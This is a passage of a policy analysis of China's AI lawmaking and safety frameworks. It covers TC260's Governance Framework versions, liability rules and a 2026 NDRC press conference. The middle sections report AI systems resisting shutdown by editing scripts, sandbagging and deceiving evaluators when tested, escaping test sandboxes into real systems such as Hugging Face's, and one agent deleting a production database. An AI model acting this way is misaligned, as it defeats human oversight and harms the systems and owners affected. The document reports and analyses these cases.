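When an incident occurs, the Model Law requires the developer to act at once to fix the problem and notify the companies that provide its system. The provider must tell users and report to the authorities how the incident happened and how far it spread, what the company and its users can do about it, and how to contact the company. If the fault arose during development, the developer must also warn its other customers and suspend the product until it has solved the problem. A provider does not have to tell users if it has effectively prevented harm to them,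 though the regulator can still require it to.

The Model Law does not define a security incident, and it leaves the details of reporting to other regulations. It is also written for models that already have a provider and users. If a model misbehaved inside the laboratory that trained it, the developer would clearly have to fix the fault, but the duty to report to the government falls on providers.

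Its sandbox article, which is shorter still, would require the National AI Office to set the conditions for joining a trial, how the trial runs, and the duties and reduced liability of participating companies. The article does not limit how long a trial can last or name the rules the office could relax. The Zhejiang draft focuses more on the ordinary burden of compliance. Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) reports that the draft responds to companies' complaints about duplicate requirements, too many steps before launch and heavy costs for small firms.

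### Open-source models and liability

The Model Law encourages open-source platforms but does not exempt open-source models from its duties. A developer that published the weights of a listed model would still need a permit. The Scholars' Draft supports open-source communities and encourages them to divide responsibility through agreements.

Later proposals are more favorable to open source. The clearest case is a Hangzhou ordinance on the AI industry, which the city's development and reform commission drafted and opened to comment until 27 August 2026. According to Hangzhou's Daily Business News (每日商报, 2026), the draft has a separate chapter on open source, an exemption from liability for open-source data and a graded safety assessment for open-source projects. The Zhejiang team developed its national proposal alongside research on this ordinance.

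The Supreme People's Court moved in the same direction on 7 September, when it issued an opinion on how courts should decide AI disputes. Shen Weixing, a law professor at Tsinghua University, explained in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026) that the opinion exempts open-source developers from paying damages because they give their work away and cannot control what others do with it. That lack of control also worries safety researchers, because a developer cannot withdraw a dangerous open-weight model once people have downloaded it. A statute could keep the exemption and still require developers to test their models before release.

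The proposals also differ on who has to prove fault. Under the Model Law, a developer or provider that fails in its duties and causes damage must pay compensation unless it proves it was not at fault. The court's opinion requires the injured person to prove fault under the Civil Code unless a law expressly says otherwise, as Sun Haoliang's *规则转译* (孙昊亮, 2026) explains. Judges are to consider the system's autonomy and transparency, the likely risks and whether the company could have prevented the harm. Self-driving cars and other physical products fall under product liability instead.

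The difference matters because a victim rarely has access to training records or internal tests. The opinion allows for a statute to shift the burden of proof, so an AI law that included the Model Law's article would change how courts decide such cases.

The Scholars' Draft would make developers, providers or users liable for misuse in various situations, according to the translators' note to Zhang and Yang's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China*. It would let developers train on copyrighted works without permission or payment if the use differed from the work's original purpose, did not interfere with its normal use and did not unreasonably harm the copyright owner. Developers would have to name the source clearly.

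Ministries can create fines of up to 200,000 yuan in their own rules. The Model Law's fines are far higher, with a maximum for serious violations of 50 million yuan or 4 per cent of the previous year's revenue. A company with revenue of 10 billion yuan could therefore be fined 400 million yuan.

### One law or many

Few Chinese jurists oppose a general AI law altogether. The editors of the symposium *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (2024), by Yang, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, wrote that faster AI legislation had become the mainstream academic view, although scholars still disagreed about its aims, structure and rules. The main dispute is whether to pass a general law now or regulate one sector at a time until the subject is better understood. Scholars are divided on this even within the CASS Institute of Law, where both Zhi and the legal scholar Wang Yi work.

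In *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* (王怡, 2026), Wang Yi argues that China should pass a single AI law now. She says the existing rules are scattered across fields and lack a common purpose, so they leave some matters unregulated and regulate others twice. She would make trust the aim of the law, because she thinks legislators who try to trade off efficiency, safety and innovation keep getting stuck.

In copyright cases, for example, the lawyer Zeng Lin told Procuratorate Daily (检察日报, 2026) that a court can use the generative AI measures to judge how much care a developer should have taken, but not as a direct basis for deciding infringement, because they are only departmental rules. An illustrator who sues over training data therefore has to rely on the copyright law, which has no article on training data.

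Zhi argues that lawmakers can fix such weaknesses one by one. In his interview with Legal Daily, he proposed clear rules on training data and liability over the next three to five years. He also wanted to move algorithm filing, transparency and safety assessment from departmental rules to a higher legal level when the time was right. That would address the low legal rank of the present rules, but not the question of which agency is in charge. Sector laws could also still miss a powerful model that its developer uses only internally, because such a model belongs to no sector.

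His own argument for small steps is that AI systems vary widely. A system that recommends videos and one that drives a car have little in common, and a law meant to cover both may contain only vague principles. Narrow rules can be precise, and they give legislators experience for later laws. *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes this pattern in self-driving cars and finance, where local experiments led to national standards. The state magazine Outlook (瞭望, 2026) likewise presents the current wave of local AI ordinances as exploratory work for future national safety rules.

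The court's opinion also supports Zhi's side, since it gives judges 24 articles on AI disputes without a new statute. But courts mostly act after someone has suffered harm and sued. They cannot create a permit system, choose a regulator or require companies to report near misses.

Supporters of a general law also answer the charge of vagueness. Xu and Zhang's *人工智能立法* (徐伟 and 张丽梅, 2024) proposes a general part with common rules and a specific part for different uses. They count an unclear regulator and rigid methods among the five faults of the present system, and want firm minimum safety requirements without letting security concerns crowd out industry. The Model Law's negative list is another way to keep a statute flexible, because the regulator could update the list without returning to the legislature.

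Both camps face a timing problem that several experts who spoke to Procuratorate Daily called the Collingridge dilemma. A new technology is easiest to control before anyone knows its risks, and by the time the risks are clear, it is hard to control. Zhi would wait until legislators understand how AI develops, how industry uses it and how well the existing rules work. These conditions are sensible, but he doesn't say how to tell when they are met, and because AI changes every few months, they could justify waiting indefinitely.

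A general AI law need not be strict. *中國人工智能立法：從防風險到求適配* (2026), an essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, warns that people who call for early, strict and all-round regulation treat AI as one thing and let anxiety guide the law. The essay uses the same theory of fit as the Zhejiang draft, which is itself a general law.

Dai Xin, deputy dean of Peking University's law school, suggested to Legal Daily that the law should concentrate on a two-layer framework. One layer would set out the values and interests that everyone in the industry must consider, and the other would specify which body makes which decisions, and by what procedure. Such a law would fit the State Council's plan for a general statute alongside narrower ones, and ministries might agree on it sooner than on the Model Law's permits. But it would leave much of the detail of testing and incident reporting to later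 regulations, which could take another year or more.

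## How loss of control became a concern of Chinese policy

The possibility of AI escaping human control entered Chinese policy through a guidance document, not a law. In September 2024, the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which writes national cybersecurity standards, published the AI Safety Governance Framework under the CAC's guidance. TC260 has issued a new version every September since. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, calls TC260 China's most influential AI standards body.

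### Versions 1.0 and 2.0

Version 1.0 had a diplomatic purpose as well as a technical one. SESEC's English edition, *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), states that the framework aims to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative, a foreign-policy proposal, and to build agreement among governments, international organisations, companies and researchers.

The drafters sorted risks into two groups, those inherent in the technology and those arising from its use, according to China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024). Loss of control was the most remote of these risks. They wrote that no one could rule out that a future AI would obtain outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report,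 describes this as the first explicit scenario of its kind in a Chinese framework.

The drafters recommended that the authorities register AI systems above a certain level of computing and reasoning ability, and require safety protection from design to maintenance. China has not adopted such a threshold. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes version 1.0 as closer to a declaration of goals and principles.

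In version 2.0, a year later, the committee described a more dramatic scenario, in which AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence before acquiring resources, replicating and seeking power. The more lasting change was a new governance principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". The committee also set out basic criteria for trustworthy AI and gave more space to indirect effects, such as those on jobs and ethics.

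In a commentary on the CAC's website, Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called the new principle a "major leap". According to China Daily, he thought the goal had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. He wrote that the framework protected national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. Chinese officials often mention these three aims together, although they require very different measures.

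### Version 3.0 and agents

TC260 released version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, at the opening of the national cybersecurity week in Jinan. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists the organisations that helped write it, including the CAC's data and technology support centre, a cyberspace research academy, other institutes and companies.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) differs from earlier versions mainly in treating some loss of control as a present fault in AI systems. Its preface says that AI is moving from answering questions to carrying out tasks and that models have begun to show self-accelerating improvement. It says people should watch whether the speed and direction of that improvement go beyond human foresight and control.

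The list of model faults, which begins with invented answers, now includes behaviour that departs from expectations. To finish a task, a model may break rules, take system permissions or outside resources without authorisation, and get around safeguards. It may even deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. The drafters cite three kinds of case from industry reports:

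- models that kept working after an instruction to shut down, by changing or disabling the shutdown script;
- models that recognised a test and deliberately did worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable result;
- models that broke out of an isolated test environment and entered real outside systems to improve their scores.

The framework names no companies, but the last case closely matches OpenAI's incident in July. The second case is particularly difficult for regulators, because good results in pre-launch tests prove little if the model can recognise the tests and adjusts its behaviour.

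Agents have their own category of risk, with four parts: identity and permissions, reasoning and planning, use of tools, and memory. Suppose a company lets an agent pay its suppliers. If the agent's account has more permissions than it needs, the agent could move money unrelated to suppliers. It could misread an instruction to settle overdue bills quickly and skip the approval step. A compromised accounting tool could feed it false invoices. If someone plants a false bank account number in its memory, it could repeat the same wrong payment for months. Only the reasoning failure necessarily involves an agent acting against its instructions. The others are closer to ordinary security failures, although an agent can make them worse by acting before anyone checks.

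Autonomous behaviour comes up again in a part on cyberattacks. An agent with a legitimate task may form the intention to attack a system and then do so itself, which in serious cases could cause a large incident without warning. In warehouses, vehicle fleets and factories, one out-of-control machine could disrupt the others working with it. The older fear of AI escaping human control altogether still appears, in a separate category of indirect risks.

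The principle on loss of control now refers directly to agents. It calls for a system of laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response to keep AI under human control at all times. Jiang Yi of the NDRC had listed much the same measures six weeks earlier.

The framework grades risks by the setting in which a system works, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used, and matches safeguards to the grade. It has separate guidance for model developers, application builders, operators and users. By far the longest of its three appendices, at about nine pages, covers the management of agent risks. The framework also recommends regulatory sandboxes. According to CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), companies are to build safety into every stage from design to withdrawal. Two of the ideas Wang Ruomeng presented in November, lifecycle safety and sandboxes, were already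 in the framework seven weeks earlier.

Two specialists from the drafting bodies explained to CCTV News how testing should change. Li Yangchun of the cyberspace research academy described repeated tests that are updated as the technology changes and that combine a company's own assessment with outside verification and spot checks by regulators. Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's support centre was unusually direct in admitting that the present compliance system has gaps. He said that China still lacked regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails.

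The framework's opening principles make innovation the first priority and call for tolerance of errors in new products, so it is not a plan to slow AI down. The same passage says China should study common international rules for catastrophic AI risks.

### Guidance without legal force

Companies are not legally required to follow the framework, but Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at China University of Political Science and Law, said regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise companies. In his interview, published in English as China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), he added that following it could help companies win users' trust.

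Its influence depends on whether other bodies turn its recommendations into standards and rules. They have begun to do this for AI agents. In spring 2026 a major standards body published a 90-page report that identified 11 threats from agents and proposed eight new standards, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* by Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation.

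On 8 May the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT jointly issued opinions on AI agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes them as China's first systematic attempt to govern agents as a separate subject. Under the opinions, developers should get better at discovering, interrupting and blocking improper behaviour by agents, and at recovering from it. Users should have the final decision over an agent's autonomous choices. The opinions also list "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Like other policy documents, they do not bind companies directly.

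Open-weight models are harder to fit into this approach. Version 3.0 criticises closed models because outsiders cannot easily audit their safety mechanisms. With open models, anyone can weaken or remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot repair every copy. The framework also prohibits certain conduct by people who download and use open-source models, as CCTV News (央视新闻) noted, but these prohibitions are only guidance.

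### What Xi and Chen said

Xi Jinping said at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control" and that the authorities should pay close attention to its intrinsic and derivative risks, which are two of the framework's categories. His speech made human control a position of the top leadership, but he did not specify what a developer should test or when officials should stop a system.

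In September, State Security Minister Chen Yixin warned of a different set of dangers in a magazine published by the CAC. He wrote that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously threaten China's critical information infrastructure. Here the danger comes from an attacker using a capable model, which may do exactly what the attacker wants.

China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) gives a fuller account of the article. Chen accused hostile forces of using generative AI and automated accounts to spread political rumours, which he called a direct threat to China's "political, institutional and ideological security". He said that foreign intelligence agencies used AI to collect state data and trade secrets, and that Chinese users leaked sensitive information by entering it into foreign AI products. He also complained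 about foreign restrictions on advanced technology. None of the dangers described involves an AI system escaping its operator's control.

| Worry | Source of the danger | Who raised it in 2026 | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | The AI system's own behaviour | Xi; TC260 | Testing, monitoring, limits on permissions, human decisions |
| Foreign models | Attackers and intelligence agencies that use them | Chen | Security reviews, a supervision platform, early warnings |
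| Political and social stability | People who use AI to spread rumours or provoke conflict | Chen | Closer coordination among departments, stronger supervision |
| Technological dependence | Foreign governments that restrict chips and software | Chen; TC260 | Research on domestic chips and software |

One law could address all four, and Chen called for faster work on specific laws covering the research, development, use and oversight of AI. But what companies have to do would depend on which of the four the law covers. For example, tighter control of political content would not stop an agent from breaking out of a test, and replacing an American model with a Chinese one would not make the agent more likely to follow instructions.

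### The incidents of 2026

The case Chinese media discussed most involved OpenAI. In July, AI agents taking part in a cybersecurity exercise broke through their isolation and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A scientific panel set up by the United Nations reviewed the case in a brief of 21 September on the risk of humans losing control of AI. According to China Central Television (CCTV), the panel found that the agents had deceived evaluators and tried to hide their cheating, and that humans had given them only a goal and had not ordered any of these steps.

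According to The Paper, a Shanghai news site, an independent investigation found that about 1,200 agents that should have been separate had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The site also listed incidents at other American companies.

| Developer | What happened | How it became known |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents entered Hugging Face's systems in July | OpenAI disclosed it in July |
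| OpenAI | An agent entered an Australian government health statistics portal in June and opened public and non-public files | OpenAI emailed Australia on 10 September; the prime minister announced it on 23 September |
| Anthropic | Its model Claude reached real outside systems during evaluations | Anthropic disclosed it |
| Google | Its model Gemini reached three real websites during tests in May | Google confirmed it in September |
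| Meta | A similar incident | Meta disclosed it in August |

The Paper warned against treating all of these as escapes, because in some cases the testers had left internet access open by mistake. A model that uses an open connection has still gone further than its testers intended, but better network settings might have prevented this. In another case, in April, a coding agent running on Claude deleted a software company's production database and its backups, though the company later recovered the data. That accident happened in ordinary commercial use and did not involve an escape.

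In response, OpenAI said on 25 September that it had paused training of its most advanced models until it was confident in additional safeguards. Three days later *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, because it deceived people more often than its predecessor and continued tasks without users' permission. Anthropic responded by commissioning an outside safety organisation to review its models' behaviour.

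In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, got around a test sandbox run by the British government's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times. In May, Concordia AI had written in a quarterly risk report, listed on its *AI Safety in China*, that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told CCTV that the incidents gave experts real cases to investigate, whereas they had previously discussed these risks through scenarios. Zeng Yi of Renmin University thought the agents had learned unethical ways of solving problems from the internet, and that developers had failed to teach them that such methods were unacceptable. He did not think the agents meant to hurt anyone.

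Hu Naying gave a more technical assessment in *Xinhua Daily Telegraph* on 28 October. She works on safety governance at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under MIIT. Hu reported that CAICT had reproduced some of the behaviour and had found that certain frontier models, under particular test conditions, exceeded their authority and attacked real systems. But she wrote that the incidents did not prove that AI was generally out of control, let alone conscious. Some of the tests were run without the protections that public products have.

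Hu proposed that developers control permissions outside the model and keep independent records of what it does, because an instruction not to go online cannot replace a network barrier. She wanted people to confirm operations involving money, important data or production equipment. She also asked for graded risk management from research to operation, better incident reporting, and new tests whenever a model gets a major update, more tools or wider permissions.

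### The Chinese model that helped

At the press conference on 3 November, Wang Ruomeng said that a Chinese model had recently helped handle an international security emergency, with good results. According to Sina Finance, he did not name the model or the incident, and he used the example to argue that countries should cooperate on AI safety.

The best match is GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI. Hugging Face, the target of the July intrusion by OpenAI's agents, said it had used GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack after American models with tighter restrictions proved less useful for the forensic work. If Wang meant this case, the core of his claim is true.

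His wording could still overstate China's role. Hugging Face's account does not show that Z.AI or the Chinese government took part in the response. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to examine the intrusion and did not credit it with stopping the agents. The case is good evidence that defenders benefit from open models with fewer restrictions. But attackers can use the same models, which is one of the dangers of open weights that the framework's drafters describe.

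### How seriously Beijing takes the risk

The Straits Times concludes from regulations and public statements that the Chinese authorities take the escape of advanced AI seriously enough to plan for it. Wang Yingchun's reading of version 2.0 supports this conclusion.

The dates suggest that China's concern about loss of control is sincere. TC260 described the risk almost two years before the Hugging Face incident, so it did not invent the idea to embarrass American companies. The concern also spread beyond TC260. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reports that by early 2025 government plans on public safety and emergencies referred to AI safety, plans for technical standards mentioned risks from frontier models, and 17 Chinese companies had endorsed a set of safety commitments. CAICT's experiments are further evidence, because a government that wanted only a diplomatic slogan would have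 little reason to reproduce the failures in a laboratory.

Sceptics look mainly at China's conduct abroad. Hart, a China specialist, said in Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) that Beijing had used AI safety talks under the Biden administration mainly to gather information about the United States. She said China had often sent foreign ministry officials without technical expertise, and that the presence of technical experts at later talks would be a sign of real intent. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*, thinks China has little willingness to make and keep robust international commitments on AI safety.

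Oxford Analytica's *China seeks to shape global AI safety* describes the framework as a sign that Beijing wants to shape global rules. Version 3.0 supports this reading, since it promotes the World AI Cooperation Organization as a forum for international governance. The state newspaper *Global Times* attacked Anthropic's calls to slow AI development as a "Cold War" tactic. Beijing may accept that the danger is real but reject any remedy that would preserve an American lead.

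We can learn less from these criticisms about policy inside China, because a foreign ministry can send the wrong people to a meeting while engineers at home work on the problem. Domestic priorities are a better test, and the evidence on them is mixed. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes an earlier CAICT report that ranked loss of control over artificial general intelligence (AI able to match people across most tasks) as a medium-to-low priority for governance. In July 2026 an institute led by MIIT began work on a new safety benchmark. The journalist Richard Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, lists its six dimensions as content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, which do not include loss of control. The benchmark is to cover 31 risks in five groups, like the existing national standard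 for generative AI.

Some also suspect that talk of loss of control gives officials an excuse to tighten their hold on industry. The CAC could use the framework's broad language to do this, particularly if a later law gave it power over research and internal testing. So far there is little sign of this, since the framework adds no permits or penalties to the CAC's existing powers.

The evidence fits real concern among technical bodies and top leaders that regulators have not yet turned into burdensome obligations. China still does not require developers to test powerful models for deception or resistance to shutdown before using them internally. Such a requirement would be stronger evidence of Beijing's priorities than another edition of the framework, because it could delay Chinese developers as well as protect the public.

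## What Wang Ruomeng said on 3 November 2026

Wang made his promises on AI safety in a single answer at a press conference about economic growth. The NDRC held it on the morning of 3 November to open a series on the 15th Five-Year Plan. National Business Daily (每日经济新闻), which had a reporter there, reported that later sessions would cover support for development, security, people's well-being and China's Belt and Road programme of building and investment abroad.

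More than 60 journalists from over 50 news organisations attended, according to the commission's notice, which the financial website CNFOL (中金在线) reposted. Wang, two other deputy directors-general of the NDRC and an official from the National Data Administration answered questions. The notice lists nine topics, from the marine economy to the use of data. Three concerned AI: the AI Plus programme, international cooperation and orderly development, which included the safety promises.

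The notice has a heading for a transcript but no text beneath it, so the fullest record of Wang's answer is in National Business Daily, which appears to print nearly all of it. The question was how China would balance development and security, given new risks in algorithm safety and ethics. Wang replied that people broadly agreed that AI brought both opportunities and risks, then described work in four areas: rules, supervision, shared responsibility and the effects on society.

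### The law, the standards and their review

Wang said China would review its experience of governing AI and speed up 基础性综合性立法, "foundational and comprehensive legislation". The word 立法 can mean one law, several laws or the work of making them. Caixin's English headline, *China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation*, is also ambiguous. A reasonable reading is that the phrase means a single general law, because Wang promised narrower laws separately and Jiang Yi had named the AI Law in July. Wang promised to speed up the work but did not promise a bill.

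"Foundational" (基础性) is a different term from "basic laws" (基本法律), which the full congress makes, so Wang's wording does not rule out a law passed by the Standing Committee. He also said the legislation would build the "four beams and eight pillars" (四梁八柱) of AI law, a stock phrase for the main frame of a structure. The phrase suits a framework statute that leaves much of the detail to other rules.

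He divided the narrower laws into two groups. One would secure or guarantee (保障) "shared elements" such as data, computing power and algorithms, and the other would regulate (规范) important uses of AI. The laws on data and computing power may therefore be as much about supplying companies with them as about restricting them. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of English-language reports, misses the difference between the two verbs and presents the plan as oversight of the resources AI systems rely on.

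Wang next mentioned "safety standards and ethical norms" covering the whole life cycle (全生命周期) of AI. The Chinese word 安全 means both safety and security, so the standards could cover stolen data and hacked servers as well as how a model behaves. Wang did not list the stages of the life cycle or say who would write the standards, but he said that safety should run through the research, use and governance of AI. If the standards follow that principle, they would apply to work inside laboratories, which the existing service rules largely do not cover.

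Wang added that because AI changes quickly, the authorities would periodically evaluate (周期性评估) how the rules were working and promptly adjust whatever no longer fitted. His word for "rules", 制度, can cover laws, ministry rules and administrative procedures. He did not say how often the reviews would happen, who would conduct them or whether the results would be public.

How much a review could change would depend on the rule's legal rank. Suppose reviewers found that a chatbot's answers to 1,000 test questions revealed little about an agent with access to a company's email. The standards body could revise the test, and the CAC and its partner agencies could amend their measures. But if the test were written into a statute, the Standing Committee would have to amend the law. Frequent review is therefore a reason to keep technical requirements out of the comprehensive law.

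China's record on revising its AI rules is mixed. TC260 updates its voluntary framework every year, but the generative AI measures, which the government called "interim" in 2023, were still in force three years later. A fixed review date would put more pressure on the ministries than a general promise to keep rules current.

### Transition periods and help with compliance

On supervision, Wang said the authorities would set reasonable transition periods (过渡期) for regulatory policies and make requirements and enforcement standards clear and predictable. A transition period gives companies time to adapt before a new duty fully applies. China's earlier AI rules allowed little time. The recommendation algorithm rules took effect about two months after the agencies issued them, the generative AI measures after about one month, and the companion rules after about three.

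Lifecycle standards would make the question harder. If a standard required records from the collection of training data onwards, a developer could not easily produce them for a model it had already trained. A transition period could let the developer test the old model in another way, or could exempt the model until its next version. But developers replace their models so often that, with a long transition period, some models could go out of use before the standard applied to them.

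Wang also promised to 寓监管于服务, roughly "regulate by providing services". Officials would give different industries guidance on how to use AI lawfully, and China would improve its assessment, advice and certification services. The stated purpose was to help companies meet their obligations at lower cost. Some of these services hardly exist yet, as a specialist at the CAC's support centre had admitted in September.

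The last item under supervision was regulatory sandboxes for different fields, with procedures for entry, testing, use and exit. Wang said the NDRC would "support building" the sandboxes. This was the only promise in the safety answer for which he named the NDRC as the body that would act, and he named no body for the law or the standards.

### Who would have to do what

Wang called the prevention of safety risks a shared responsibility and gave a task to each of four groups. Government departments were to coordinate better and work towards 监管结果互认, the mutual recognition of regulatory results. A company whose chatbot falls under more than one set of rules might then submit one security assessment that several agencies accept. That would save money, but a mistake in the assessment would affect every agency that relied on it.

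Industry bodies were to encourage consensus and self-regulation agreements. Wang promised more learning materials and regular educational events to improve the public's understanding of AI ethics and risks.

Translation changes the sentence on companies the most. Wang said the government would 推动 ("push" or "promote") developers and operators to strengthen their awareness of risk management, promptly disclose safety risks, and report incidents and vulnerabilities on their own initiative. He used the same verb for mutual recognition between agencies, consensus within industry and the official listing of new occupations, none of which is an order to a company. Chinese statutes usually express a duty with 应当 ("shall") or 必须 ("must"), and neither word appears in the sentence on companies.

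He also said companies should disclose (披露) risks, but report (上报) incidents and vulnerabilities. The second verb means to report upwards, normally to an authority. He did not say which authority, or whether the public would learn of the incidents.

Wang discussed disclosure under shared responsibility, separately from the legislation, and committed the government to encouraging companies to disclose. The planned law might still require reporting, and officials can press companies hard without a statute. But to say that "China will require AI companies to report incidents" is to predict a later law rather than translate what he said.

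### Jobs, rights and mental health

The fourth part of the answer was about people affected by AI, starting with work. Wang said the government would watch how AI changed the structure of employment and use AI to create jobs and new businesses. It would also push to add jobs such as model trainer and data labeller to the national classification of occupations. Official recognition can make it easier to set skills standards and organise training, but it does not create vacancies.

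For people whose jobs AI might replace, Wang promised closer monitoring and early warnings, and a social security system better connected to changes in jobs and ways of working. This would matter, for example, to someone who leaves a salaried post for freelance data labelling and loses an employer's contributions. He also called for social protection that was 兜底性 (providing a safety net) and 普惠性 (open to everyone). He did not announce a new benefit, a retraining programme or any limit on dismissals. Other ministries were already working on the subject. National Business Daily lists a July report that the human resources ministry would speed up a system for assessing AI's effects on employment.

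Wang named algorithmic discrimination, deepfakes and leaks of private information as threats to people's rights. He called for better technology for tracing misuse, firm action against crimes committed with AI, and special protection for older people and minors. The 2025 labelling rules already help with tracing. To protect mental health, he wanted clearer boundaries between people and machines, measures against addiction and emotional dependence, and wider access to psychological help. The rules on AI companions, in force since July, already cover much of this.

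Chinese outlets gave this part of the answer a lot of space. National Business Daily put job losses in its headline. China National Radio's *“十五五”培育壮大新动能 政策发力点进一步明晰* (2026) covers jobs, rights and mental health at length but leaves out the comprehensive law, the standards and the sandboxes.

### The answer on international cooperation

Wang referred most directly to the incidents of 2026 in separate remarks on international cooperation, which Eastmoney (东方财富网) and Sina Finance had both published by 11:10 that morning. He said several AI safety incidents had occurred around the world since the start of the year, and mentioned the Chinese model that had helped to deal with one of them. He argued from this that no single company, industry or country could solve the problem alone.

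Wang wanted countries to align their regulatory frameworks, develop safety standards together, and coordinate on vulnerability notices, risk warnings and emergency response, preferably through multilateral bodies. According to Xinhua's *深化拓展“人工智能+”行动 推动海洋经济高质量发展* (2026), he said that 38 countries had joined the World AI Cooperation Organization as founding members and that China was working to make it fully operational.

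Wang mentioned vulnerability notices in both answers. The safety answer was about companies reporting flaws, presumably to Chinese authorities, while the international answer was about countries cooperating on notices of flaws. Wang did not say whether information that a company reported at home would go to other governments.

### How the press reported it

Outlets chose very different parts of the press conference. The table covers Wang's remarks on safety and leaves out what other officials said.

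| Outlet | Comprehensive law | Sandboxes | Disclosure by companies | Jobs | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Business Daily | Yes | Yes | Government will "push" for it | Yes | No |
| Xinhua | Yes | Yes | No | New occupations only | No |
| China National Radio | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Caixin | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Phoenix | "AI legislation" | Yes | Companies "need to" | Yes | Yes |

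Phoenix's (凤凰网) report differs most from the others because it retells an American account for Chinese readers. It credits Bloomberg with the idea that China was fitting a "safety valve" to AI. Its quotation from Wang also differs from the one in National Business Daily, although both outlets present the quotation as his own words in Chinese. Most likely, someone translated his remarks into English and then back into Chinese.

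| Subject | Wang's wording in National Business Daily | Wording in Phoenix |
|---|---|---|
| The law | 基础性综合性立法, foundational and comprehensive legislation | 人工智能立法, AI legislation |
| Data, computing power and algorithms | 保障 shared elements: secure them | 支持 the development of core elements: support it |
| Companies' part | The government will 推动 (push) them | They 需 (need to) act |
| Managing risk | Strengthen awareness of it | Strengthen it |
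| Incidents and vulnerabilities | 上报, report upwards | 披露, disclose |

Two of these changes affect the meaning. "Need to" turns a government effort into an obligation for companies. Changing reporting upwards to disclosing suggests companies would publish their incidents, when Wang may have meant only that they should tell the authorities.

The talk of AI escaping human control very probably came from Bloomberg too. The accounts of Wang's answers by National Business Daily, Xinhua, China National Radio, Caixin and Sina Finance do not use 失控, the usual Chinese term for loss of control, or any equivalent. Phoenix opens with "loss of control" alarms in Silicon Valley and calls keeping powerful AI under human command a question for the whole world, but attributes neither remark to Wang. AiSeek, which also drew on Bloomberg's report, describes the plan as among the most comprehensive efforts to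 deal with AI that could escape human control.

The English-language press had already used this frame. On 14 September, The Straits Times had published its Reuters article on Chinese preparations for such an escape. Chinese officials had used similar language too. On 15 September, when a journalist asked about American calls to slow down AI, the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that safeguards should keep AI from "getting out of control", according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). Wang had said in July that AI must remain under human control.

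Bloomberg's framing therefore fits Chinese policy in general but overstates how much of this announcement was about losing control of AI. Lifecycle standards and incident reports could help prevent that, but most of what Wang proposed, including privacy protection, job monitoring and cheaper compliance, would be useful even if AI systems always stayed under their operators' control.

### What was new and what was missing

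The promise of a comprehensive law repeated commitments from May and July. TC260's framework had recommended lifecycle safety and sandboxes in September, and the outline of the Five-Year Plan had called for exploring "sandbox supervision", according to Phoenix. NDRC vice-chairman Zhou Haibing had already said on 17 June that China would explore international regulatory cooperation to prevent AI risks, National Business Daily reported. Wang added vulnerability notices and emergency response to that general offer.

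Wang went further than in his July remarks by describing how regulation should work. Periodic evaluation, transition periods, mutual recognition and the push for companies to report incidents all seem to be new in the NDRC's public statements. Apart from incident reporting, these additions would mainly make regulation more flexible or less expensive for companies, as one would expect from an economic planning agency. The announcement was therefore less of a crackdown than some headlines suggested.

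Wang did not present a draft of the law or name a body to write one. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* notes that the legislature put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but that no official draft had come out. Wang also set no threshold of computing power or ability above which a model would face stricter rules. He did not define a safety incident or mention penalties for companies that broke the standards or hid an incident. He did not name a lead regulator, and his call for better coordination among departments suggests that several would continue to share the work.

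His colleagues were more precise about industry. Ren Zhongbao, another deputy director-general, said that the annual output of "emerging pillar industries" could double to more than 10 trillion yuan by 2030, and that the NDRC had chosen a first batch of 136 major projects for applying new technology. Wang gave no figures in his answer on safety, and the only time frame he mentioned was the five-year plan, so a comprehensive AI law passed in 2030 would still be consistent with what he said.

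## Disclosing risks and reporting incidents and vulnerabilities
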